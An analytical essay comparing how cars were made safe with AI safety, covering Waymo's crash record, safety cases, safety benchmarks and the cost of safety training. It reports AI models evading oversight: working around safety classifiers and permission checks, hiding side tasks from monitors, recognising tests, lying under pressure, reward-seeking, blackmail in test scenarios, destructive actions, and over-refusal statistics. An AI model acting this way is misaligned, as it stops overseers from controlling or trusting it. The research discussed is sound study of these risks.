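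Chatbot companies have begun to face lawsuits. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, and in 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her product-liability claims go ahead. The parents of another teenager have sued OpenAI. As in a car crash, each case has a known victim and a company that can pay. But Shavell's conditions fail for the largest harms. If a company worth $500 billion caused $10 trillion of damage, it could pay at most a twentieth of that, so the threat of a lawsuit would give it far too little reason to be careful. Liability is also a weak deterrent when nobody can trace an attack to the model that helped with it.

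The European Commission has the strongest legal powers over general-purpose AI. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers cover harm to bystanders as well as to customers. If NHTSA's history is a guide, their effect will depend a good deal on whether the Commission demands safeguards that companies don't yet have or mostly requires what they already do, and on what the courts let it enforce.

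The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, has published safety grades for AI companies since 2024. It mostly grades their policies and practices, whereas IIHS crash-tests the cars themselves. A tester who wanted to protect bystanders could follow Euro NCAP's 2009 change and withhold the top grade from any model that serves its users well but readily helps them harm others.

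## Can AI be made safe by learning from failures, as cars were?

A tester can grade a car or an AI model only on dangers that somebody has already thought of. Carmakers and regulators discovered many dangers by studying crashes, and changed cars so that similar crashes would do less harm. Huang relies on this process when he says that planes and cars became safe because people used them.

### From a crash to a new standard

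Crash tests find weaknesses before a car goes on sale, but they cover only a few kinds of crash. To find the weaknesses that tests miss, NHTSA has recorded every fatal crash on American public roads since 1975, and it collects complaints from owners. Most new cars carry an event data recorder, which saves the speed, braking and seat-belt use from about the last five seconds before a crash. When several crashes look alike, investigators examine the wrecks and the data. A defect in one model leads to a recall, and a problem across the industry can lead to a new standard, as when NHTSA added child dummies to the airbag tests.

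Learning from failures can take a long time. In 1998 a researcher at the insurer State Farm noticed 21 claims in which the tread had peeled off a Firestone tyre, mostly on Ford Explorers, and told NHTSA. The agency didn't open an investigation until 2000. Firestone recalled 6.5 million tyres that August, and NHTSA eventually linked the tyres to 271 deaths. Congress then made manufacturers report claims of deaths and injuries to the agency early, and required new cars to warn drivers of low tyre pressure.

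Twenty-one claims were enough to reveal a pattern because the crashes happened separately and each left a tyre to examine. People could also keep driving while investigators worked out the cause.

### How many miles would prove a car safe?

Crashes are good at revealing a fault. The absence of crashes is much weaker evidence that a new kind of car is safe. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to provide such evidence. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If a car has a chance $F$ of a death in any one mile, its chance of covering $n$ miles without a death is $(1-F)^n$. For 95 percent confidence, a car as dangerous as human drivers should have only a 5 percent chance of such a clean record:

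$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 1.09\times10^{-8})} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover the roughly 275 million miles required to test their death rate. A single death during the test would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Injuries and minor crashes are more common, so testing their rates would take far less driving.

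| Miles needed to show that the car is | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if nothing goes wrong | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The distances in the second row allow for failures during the test and give an 80 percent chance of showing that the car is safer. For a car only 5 percent better, it would take 215 billion miles to show a lower death rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety".

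*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that this estimate, like similar ones from Mobileye and Volvo, relies on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The objection hardly affects the figure of 11 billion miles, because about 100 people would die over that distance. It matters for cars that are much safer than human drivers. If a car is 80 percent safer, the formula behind the second row gives 177 million miles, which can't be right when even a perfect record requires 275 million. An exact calculation gives about 580 million. A very safe car can therefore be shown to be safer than human drivers in a small fraction of 11 billion miles, but large numbers of them would still have to be on the road first.

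Safety engineers also replied that developers already know something about a car before they road-test it. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on an engineers' mailing list, proposed asking how much the driving adds to developers' existing confidence in the car. Suppose earlier tests leave a 10 percent chance that a car has a hidden flaw that would cause 5 deaths per 100 million miles, and a 90 percent chance that it would cause 0.2 deaths over the same distance. After 50 million miles without a death, the chance of the flaw falls to about 1 percent. A modest amount of driving can therefore nearly rule out a very dangerous car, provided the developers' initial confidence was justified.

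### Waymo's record

Waymo now has enough miles to test these calculations. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with police-reported crashes of ordinary passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and it counts crashes regardless of fault. The table gives approximate counts, some calculated from Waymo's percentages.

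| Crashes involving | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| An airbag firing in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| An injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| An injured cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| An injured motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Chance alone can't explain these differences. Even for the three most serious crashes, the reduction would be at least about 85 percent after allowing for chance. Waymo did least well in rear-end collisions, where injury crashes fell by 48 percent, perhaps because a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

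The comparison depends on which human crashes and drivers are included. Waymo raises the human injury figure to account for the roughly 32 percent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74 percent instead of 82. The human drivers also include drunk drivers and people in old cars. But a study led by the insurer Swiss Re, with Waymo's collaboration, compared Waymo with human drivers of recent car models over 25 million miles and still found 90 percent fewer injury claims. IIHS also estimates a 68 percent lower crash rate, so the benefit is very probably real and large.

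Waymo's effect on deaths is harder to judge. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's minimum. Waymo's record includes a death. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it doesn't yet have enough miles for a meaningful comparison. In its simulation of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 percent of crashes when it replaced the other driver, but these results depend on how realistic the simulation was.

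The figures also leave out freeways, where Waymo has had the most trouble. In June 2026 it recalled almost 4,000 cars because their software could fail to recognise construction zones and closed ramps. According to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026), every recalled car had the fault. Waymo's cars entered closed lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November, and three times on 9 November. The next day, one drove onto the shoulder to overtake police who were slowing traffic.

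California barred Waymo from its freeways on 11 November. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the state acted because the cars kept entering work zones despite earlier corrective measures. Waymo then took its cars off freeways everywhere. This was Waymo's second halt in California that year, according to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, describes the two recalls that followed, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed lanes, and the other concerned cars that didn't stay stopped when police signalled them to. Waymo had fixed one of the faults with new software before filing the recall, but was still working on a remedy for the other.

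The closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so regulators and the company could act before anyone was hurt. But the June recall didn't fix the problem. Software corrected for the cases engineers have seen may still fail in a work zone with different cones, signs and vehicles.

### Standards for faults that nobody can count in advance

Engineers can't wait for cars to drive billions of miles, so they also use a car's design and components to argue that it is safe. The ISO 26262 standard covers parts that break and software that departs from its specification. It helps little if the specification omits potholes, or if a working camera sometimes fails to recognise a pedestrian.

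ISO 21448 covers hazards like these, in which nothing has broken. Engineers look for scenes that the sensors or software might handle badly, test them, improve the design, and keep looking for new scenes after the car goes on sale. For a car with an attentive driver, they can set an acceptable failure rate and check it on the road. If lane-keeping may fail once in 1,000 hours, about 3,000 hours without a failure give 95 percent confidence that it meets that target. The acceptable rate for a driverless car is far too low to check this way, so engineers have to divide a target for the whole car into targets for its components. Werling and colleagues write that ISO 21448 "stays vague on how to accomplish that".

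ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, published in December 2024, extends both standards to components that use machine learning. No line of code in a neural network contains the rule for recognising a pedestrian, so engineers also have to justify the training data and the tools. The aim is "a convincing safety assurance claim for the absence of unreasonable risk". Like ISO 21448, the document does not specify how to derive the target that the learned component has to meet.

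A further difficulty is that retraining changes the network engineers have already tested. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) argues that this makes earlier validation obsolete, and that nobody can yet expect formal proofs of safety for such complex systems. It recommends checking continuously whether the data a car encounters in use still resemble the data used to train and test it. If they don't, developers can improve the system or restrict where it operates, as Waymo did when it took its cars off freeways.

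Under the American standard UL 4600, a developer brings the evidence together in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The developer has to state its claims, why the evidence supports them and what could prove them wrong. The standard doesn't set a minimum number of miles driven. Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether a new version of its software is ready, and later checks that decision against the crash record. The record can't replace the safety case, partly because many versions of the software drove the 271 million miles it covers.

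Evidence from the road also needs to show what kind of failure occurred. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that decides when a car should intervene. The monitor can brake when there is no hazard or fail to brake when there is one. If the log counts failures without recording which kind occurred, an assessor who is trying to be cautious may still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion. When a car brakes and doesn't crash, there is also no direct evidence of whether it needed to brake.

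### Safety cases for advanced AI

Safety cases began formally in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. The UK AI Security Institute began working on safety cases for the most advanced AI models in 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to them in their safety frameworks. In a safety case, a developer can argue that a model can't cause a certain harm, that controls would stop it, or that it can be trusted not to try.

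Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined part of an argument of the first type, which claimed that a model posed no unacceptable risk of helping with cyberattacks. That part had seven components, all of which had to hold. Reaching 95 percent confidence in the conclusion would require about 99.3 percent confidence in each component, since $0.993^7 \approx 0.95$. With 90 percent confidence in each, confidence in the conclusion would be only 48 percent. The researchers doubt that developers can reach 99.3 percent when a component depends on a judgement about the future, and a full safety case would have many more than seven components.

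A developer could improve the odds that a claim is right by giving two separate arguments for it, provided they didn't share a mistaken assumption. Barrett and colleagues also point out that advanced AI has no equivalent of ISO 26262 that sets how much checking is enough.

Safety engineers have criticised the way AI researchers adapted safety cases. In aviation, an engine is safe because its designers made careful decisions from the start, and testing is one step among many. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, say that safety cases for AI are mostly arguments, made at release, that testers found nothing wrong. They want the argument to begin before training, cover choices such as what data to leave out, and continue until the developer retires the model. Otherwise, they warn, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document that approves a decision already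 made.

The criticism is fair, especially of arguments that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because better prompting or tools may reveal the ability later. But following the aviation method would be harder for AI than the comparison with engines suggests. An engine designer can calculate the stress on a turbine blade, while AI developers, even if they choose training data carefully, can't yet calculate how it will affect a model's honesty in a new situation.

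### Tegmark's objection to learning from mistakes

Max Tegmark accepts that trial and error worked for earlier technologies. In *Life 3.0* (2017) he recounts how people discovered fire, had accidents with it, and then invented the fire extinguisher and the fire brigade. Similarly, they came up with seat belts and airbags after car crashes. But as technology becomes more powerful, a single mistake can do more harm, until the harm exceeds anything people could gain by learning from it. Tegmark thinks that nuclear weapons are already that powerful and that superhuman AI would be too. He wants developers to work out what could go wrong beforehand, as NASA did before it sent people to the Moon.

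Kalra and Paddock's formula supports part of this argument. Suppose AI companies release 100 powerful systems and none causes a catastrophe. At 95 percent confidence, that record rules out only risks above about 3 percent per release. If the risk were 3 percent, the chance of another 100 releases without a catastrophe would be about 5 percent. A company couldn't improve its estimate by waiting for a few catastrophes, the way a car regulator can with crashes.

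Waymo cites later modelling by RAND in which releasing driverless cars when they are only slightly better than human drivers saves more lives than waiting until they are much better. Frazier and Thierer similarly argue for R Street Institute that "real-world results, not speculative fears, must dictate governance". Both arguments make sense for cars, because the people who die in early crashes can be weighed against the people whom better cars save later. Neither resolves Tegmark's worry that one bad result could leave nobody able to act on it.

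NASA's record complicates Tegmark's example. Three Apollo astronauts died in a fire on the launch pad in January 1967, and NASA redesigned the spacecraft before anyone flew to the Moon. NASA planned ahead, but it also learned from a deadly failure much smaller than the worst the programme could have suffered. Tegmark's argument is strongest where a large failure would come without smaller ones first, or where the smaller ones don't resemble it.

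### Four ways in which AI differs from cars

Car crashes and AI failures can both do irreversible harm, but AI could do it on a larger scale. A car can hit only what is near it, while a pathogen designed with an AI model's help could spread around the world. An AI model may also be impossible to recall. Waymo could take its whole fleet off freeways within days, but a company that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, can't retrieve the copies. These differences matter little for most everyday harms, such as a wrong answer or a deleted file.

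An AI model could behave differently when it is being tested, as some cars have. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only while the test ran. Researchers discovered the excess pollution by measuring it on the road. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, whereas an AI model could develop similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it. Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that leading language models could often tell a test from ordinary use. That doesn't prove that the models behave worse when they think nobody is testing them, but it makes a good test result less reassuring.

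Suppose a model misbehaves in one real task in 1,000, recognises 90 percent of tests and behaves well in those. Testers would measure a rate of one in 10,000, and running more tests of the same kind wouldn't correct the error. As with the diesels, the remedy is to measure behaviour in real use. This works less well if the model can also tell when someone is monitoring it.

Waymo can list the cities and types of road where its cars operate, and remove one that causes trouble. But people use the same language model to write poems, give medical advice and run company accounts, and nobody can list all of its uses, let alone test them. Crashes can be counted per mile, but a model's errors have no good equivalent unit, since one task may be a two-line email and another a week of programming. There is also nothing like police crash records to show how often human assistants make the same mistakes.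 Developers can narrow the problem by judging one use at a time. For example, a bank that lets a model sort invoices can count the model's errors and compare them with its clerks' errors.

Suppose a software update gives every car in a fleet a fault that appears once in 10,000 hours of driving. A person who drives 500 hours a year would meet it about once in 20 years, but 4,488 cars on the road together would meet it about every two hours. This helps the company find the fault quickly. It can then repair every car at once with another update, which is a great advantage over replacing airbags one by one. But shared software can also make many cars fail together. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, traffic lights went dark and Waymos stopped at junctions across the affected area.

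Most faults in driving software still cause separate incidents, because each car has to encounter the conditions that trigger the fault. AI agents connected to the internet could all receive the same malicious instruction within minutes, so the first failure noticed could also be the largest. Releasing an update to a small group of users first gives some protection. If a fault appears once in 100,000 tasks and the group's agents perform a million tasks a day, the company should see about ten failures on the first day. But it would miss a fault that appears only on a certain date, or only when the model has wider permissions.

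### Which AI risks can people learn from?

Most of the harm AI does is small and frequent, so the methods that worked for cars suit much of it. Reporting has begun to improve. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and a California law has required large developers to report critical ones since January 2026. These reports still fall well short of NHTSA's national record, and they will be of limited use if they count incidents without explaining what the model did and which safeguards failed.

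Gradual release helps too. Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot projects and rules that regulators review on a schedule and change as evidence comes in. AI companies can follow this advice by starting with a few customers and narrow permissions, unless competition pushes them to skip the early stages.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. If they are right, society will have more time to notice failures and respond. They also call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience could include backups that an attacker can't reach, faster repair of vulnerable software, or better detection of new diseases. Such measures can turn some disasters into failures that people survive and study. They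 help less if the dangerous system is still inside a laboratory, where slow adoption by other organisations gives no protection.

| Risk | Do survivable failures come first? | Can investigators find the cause? | How much can people learn from failures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, faulty code, deleted files | Yes, constantly | Usually | Most of what they need |
| Harm to vulnerable users | Yes, though some are fatal | Often, if they can see the conversations | A lot, at a human cost |
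| Cyberattacks that use AI | Often, but attacks can spread | Sometimes, since attackers hide | A lot, if defenders repair systems faster than attackers adapt |
| Help with a biological weapon | Perhaps only failed attempts | Seldom | Little |
| Loss of control over a very capable system | Only lesser misbehaviour, if any | Not if the system conceals it | Little, unless the lesser cases resemble the serious one |

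For the last two risks, developers have to learn from precursors. In Werling and colleagues' pedestrian example, the precursor is a miss by a single sensor, which engineers could count without waiting for the car to hit anyone. For AI, a precursor might be a model trying to switch off its monitoring in an experiment, or a filter letting a dangerous request through. Car engineers know how single misses combine, because the car fails to brake if two of its three sensors miss the same pedestrian. AI developers know much less about how a current model's attempt to switch off its monitoring relates to what a far more capable system would do.

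## In AI itself, do capability and safety rise together?

Researchers can't yet test far more capable AI systems, but they can compare existing models to see which kinds of bad behaviour become rarer as capability rises. If Jensen Huang is right that safety improves along with the technology, most kinds should become rarer. Some do, but others show no clear connection with capability or get worse.

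### Safety tests that mostly measure capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked how closely common safety tests follow general ability. They first needed a single number for capability. They took 12 ordinary benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and rescaled each so that the average model scored 0 and the standard deviation was 1. They then looked for the weighted sum of scores on which the models differed most, known as the first principal component:

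$$C_i = \sum_j w_j\, z_{ij}$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is model $i$'s rescaled score on benchmark $j$, and $w_j$ is that benchmark's weight. This single capability score captured 71 percent of the variation among 26 chat models, because a model that is good at mathematics is usually good at the other subjects. Ren and colleagues then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings agree completely, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

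| Test | A high score means that the model | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives the kind of answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Shows fewer social stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts meant to get round its restrictions | −0.31 |
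| MACHIAVELLI | Commits few ethical violations in text-based games | −0.53 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of the two main American college entrance exams correlate at 0.82. So researchers learn little from a model's score on the first two tests that they couldn't have guessed from its capability. Ren and colleagues found this pattern in about half of the safety benchmarks they examined. They call it safetywashing when a company presents such a gain in capability as progress on safety.

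Jensen Huang would expect a high correlation, but it supports his view only if the test measures safe behaviour. ETHICS measures whether a model can recognise that an act is wrong. A model can do that and still act badly, just as a driver can pass the theory test and still speed. On tests of what models do, such as flattering the user or breaking rules in a game, more capable models tended to do worse. The correlation in the last row follows almost by definition, since knowing a lot of biology is part of being capable. But that knowledge is also a real danger, and it is the main reason that developers put filters around their models.

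A safety score can improve with capability just because of how it is calculated. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. A model that is always 90 percent confident and right 90 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 60 percent confident and right 60 percent of the time. The Brier score, a popular measure of calibration, averages the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. The score is 0.09 for the first model and 0.24 for the second, which makes the more accurate model look better calibrated. Across language models, Ren and colleagues found that Brier scores correlated with accuracy at 0.96, while a direct measure of calibration error correlated at only 0.20.

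### Stricter models and safer ones

More recent studies cover more models and make it harder to speak of safety as one quantity. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Capability tests mostly ranked the models similarly, but safety tests meant to measure the same thing often ranked them quite differently. Some safety scores tracked capability instead. In one bias test, for example, models are asked which of two people who go to the gym together is strong, with no information about their strength. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may get this wrong because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly, and accuracy on this test followed the reasoning benchmarks more closely than other tests of bias. The score on this test is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

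Desai and colleagues also found that models that refused more harmful requests tended to refuse more harmless ones. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports the same pattern across 134 models. Scores on two tests of refusing harmful requests correlated at 0.89 with each other and at about −0.7 with scores on a test of answering harmless requests that look harmful. This is the same threshold trade-off as in automatic braking. On a benchmark that includes only harmful requests, a stricter model looks like an improvement even if it also refuses more harmless ones.

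One benchmark for AI agents gives a good score to a model that answers "unsafe" every time. It contains records of agents' actions, 52.7 percent of them unsafe, and its headline score combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" answers that are correct. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, calculated that always answering "unsafe" would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models they tested.

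Wang and colleagues also found that, as agents, more capable models completed more customer-service tasks, with a correlation of 0.60. But more capable models also seemed to behave worse in fictional scenarios that gave them a chance to blackmail someone or leak secrets. The correlation between capability and avoiding such behaviour was −0.44 among 21 models and −0.16 when the researchers extended the sample to 40, though there were too few data to tell whether the difference between the two figures was real. Neither figure supports the idea that capability makes agents behave well. The share of bad decisions ranged from 1 percent for OpenAI's o3-mini to 85 percent for Mistral-Large. Models of similar capability from different companies also differed in safety, so what a company does with its model probably matters a good deal.

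### Claude in 2026

Comparing successive models from one company removes some of those differences. Anthropic releases its most capable model as Claude Fable for general use and as Claude Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, for vetted customers.

The clearest improvement is in resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent will read. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in June, reports that Mythos 5 had the best result yet recorded on a test by the security company Gray Swan. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5's successor was the company's most robust model so far on an external test of the same threat. But Mythos 5 scored between two earlier Claude models on coding and computer-use safety tests, so progress wasn't uniform. The results also don't show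 how much of the improvement came from greater capability and how much from whatever Anthropic did specifically to resist these attacks.

| | Mythos 5, June 2026 | Mythos 5.1, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall behaviour in Anthropic's tests | About level with Opus 4.8, slightly behind Mythos Preview | Better than Mythos 5, slightly worse than Opus 5 |
| Single harmful requests | Similar to earlier models | Somewhat more bad responses than recent models |
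| Following explicit constraints | Sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to finish a task | Less likely than earlier models to ignore constraints |
| Anthropic's estimate of alignment risk | Very low | Low |

The third row is encouraging, though it doesn't show a measured fall in destructive actions. In its monitoring, Anthropic still caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very occasionally starting other agents with permission checks switched off. These cases made up less than 0.01 percent of the outputs monitored, and in all of them the model was trying to complete the user's task.

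The last row shows the risk rating worsening from "very low" in June to "low" in September. The June card's summary first gave "low", but Anthropic (2026) corrected it to "very low" two weeks later to match the body of the document. Anthropic attributed the September change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. It therefore rated the newer model riskier, even though that model behaved better overall than Mythos 5 in the same kind of audit. The two judgements are compatible because an audit measures how a model behaves under test, and the incidents made Anthropic less confident in what it could infer from that behaviour.

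Mythos 5.1 was also among the best models Anthropic had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks undetected. The company takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. In this case, greater capability makes monitoring a less reliable safeguard, even if the model's goals haven't changed.

### Admitting ignorance

Jensen Huang describes safety partly as checking for uncertainty, so a fair test of his position is whether a model that doesn't know a fact says so or makes something up. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses on the questions it fails to answer correctly. In November 2026 it reported a rate of 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. In October it reported 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

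If two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions, one that guesses at the first of these rates will give about 24 wrong answers and one that guesses at the last will give about 2. All four were leading models in the same autumn, so differences in capability can't explain such a wide gap. Of Google's two models, Carbon scored nine points higher than Argon on the firm's general index and guessed more often. The settings for how long each model reasons varied somewhat, but the developers' choices in training probably explain most of the difference. On factual questions, Mythos 5.1 likewise declined to answer less often than Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

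Lying is a different failure, in which a model knows the answer but says something else. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates lying from error by finding out what a model believes and then pressuring it to say otherwise. Among 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Those models are now old, but the pattern hasn't disappeared. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than its recent predecessors, mostly when a customer instructed it to assert falsehoods that it judged fairly harmless.

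### Learning to please the grader

Developers now get much of a model's ability from reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores the model's attempts at a task and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The model could learn to do what the developer wants or to do whatever the grader rewards, and the two look identical as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants.

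*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a capability-focused training run with no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task.

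| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | When it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The copies differed only in what the documents had taught them, so the difference between their results measures how much the model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader. That dependence grew greatly during training. Højmark and colleagues found that it also grew, but less steeply, when the choice was only about coding style, although the trend varied from task to task. In a separate model deliberately trained to cheat on tests, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 points, compared with 33 in the ordinary version.

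No customer used these versions of o3, and safety training might have reduced the effect. But the experiment is direct evidence that training can make a model more capable and less trustworthy at the same time. It also makes some good results from other tests less reassuring, because a model that has learned to pursue high scores will behave well in a safety test if the test appears to reward good behaviour.

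### What safety training costs

If capability doesn't reliably bring safety, developers have to add safety, and they may have to give up some capability to do so. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the idea of such an "alignment tax" to a 2021 paper by Amanda Askell and colleagues. A similar trade-off had appeared earlier in image recognition, where training a network to resist deliberately altered pictures made it less accurate on normal ones.

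Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured how much capability a model with 32 billion parameters lost through safety training. Other researchers had already trained the model to reason step by step. The study compared two short courses of safety training, each using 1,000 harmful questions. In one, every example had a brief fixed thought followed by a refusal. In the other, called SafeChain, the examples contained long reasoning before the answer.

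| Model | Average accuracy on three reasoning tests | Harmful answers to harmful questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on brief refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Or trained on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Brief refusals made the model almost harmless but lowered its accuracy by 30.9 points, leaving it worse at reasoning than it was before reasoning training. SafeChain lowered accuracy by only 7.1 points but left nearly a third of the answers harmful. The second row is as important as the last two, because reasoning training had more than tripled the rate of harmful answers in the first place. In a different reasoning model, SafeChain lowered the score on a science test by 8 points and the rate of harmful answers rose by one point, so the developer would have lost capability without making the model safer.

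These figures don't reliably show how much capability a commercial model would lose to safety training. The researchers trained on safety examples alone, without any material to maintain the model's reasoning ability. The test of harm was also crude, and one of its supposedly harmful questions asked for a Spanish swear word.

### How engineers lowered the price

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, mixed reasoning problems into the safety training and also changed the training step itself. Each step of training adjusts the model's parameters in some direction. Call the direction that improves safety $g_s$ and the one that improves reasoning $g_r$. If the two conflict, their inner product is negative, and the method removes the part of the safety step that works against reasoning:

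$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\; g_s\cdot g_r)}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\, g_r$$

Suppose a model has only two parameters, the safety step is (3, −1) and the reasoning step is (0, 1). The inner product is −1, so the corrected safety step is (3, 0). The correction keeps the change to the first parameter and removes the change to the second, which would have harmed reasoning. If the steps are small enough, the corrected safety step does not harm reasoning on the training problems.

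On a 7-billion-parameter model, the average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while general ability fell only from 65.5 to 64.8. The correction played a modest part in preserving general ability. Without it, the model scored another 2.5 points lower on a mathematics test and 1.2 lower on a coding test. Mixing in the reasoning problems helped about as much or more.

But the safety training still made the model somewhat less useful in a way that the reasoning scores did not measure. In tests that use harmless questions with alarming wording, the version with those scores refused 48 percent, compared with 5 percent for the original model. Sun and colleagues then added harmless prompts to the training, which lowered the refusal rate to 22 percent but also reduced resistance to harmful prompts by about 3 points.

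Other researchers have found different ways to reduce the loss of reasoning ability from safety training. One method freezes the parameters that matter most for reasoning during safety training. *ThinkSafe* (2026) has the model write its own safety examples, so that training doesn't shift its reasoning towards another model's. This made a very small model safer and left it with about the same reasoning ability as a standard method did.

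### The price of a filter

A company can also check a model's inputs and outputs without changing the model itself. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are separate, smaller language models that do this. One checks the user's request, and another checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it midway. Anthropic trains both on examples that a language model generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects.

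*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of a safeguard for AI models. Outsiders spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype, and nobody found a technique that reliably extracted detailed answers about dangerous weapons, but the prototype refused far too many harmless requests. In a test of 10,000 artificial attacks, an improved version cut the share that succeeded from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. It increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 percent and raised refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points.

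Later versions cost much less. *Exstill* (2026) cites Anthropic's estimates that the overhead has fallen to about 1 percent of computing on Claude Opus 4 traffic, and that over a month the system refused 0.05 percent of harmless queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5. One way to save that much is to let a cheap screen look at everything and call in a stronger classifier only when the screen is suspicious. If the screen adds 0.5 percent to the cost and passes on 2 percent of traffic to a classifier that adds 24 percent, the total is

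$$0.5\% + 0.02 \times 24\% \approx 1\%$$

The two overhead figures come from different models, and a filter of a given size adds proportionately less overhead to a bigger model. The two refusal figures also measure slightly different things. Even so, the fall in overhead from about a quarter to about a hundredth is too large to be mostly due to these differences, and it is the best example in AI of a whole trade-off curve shifting.

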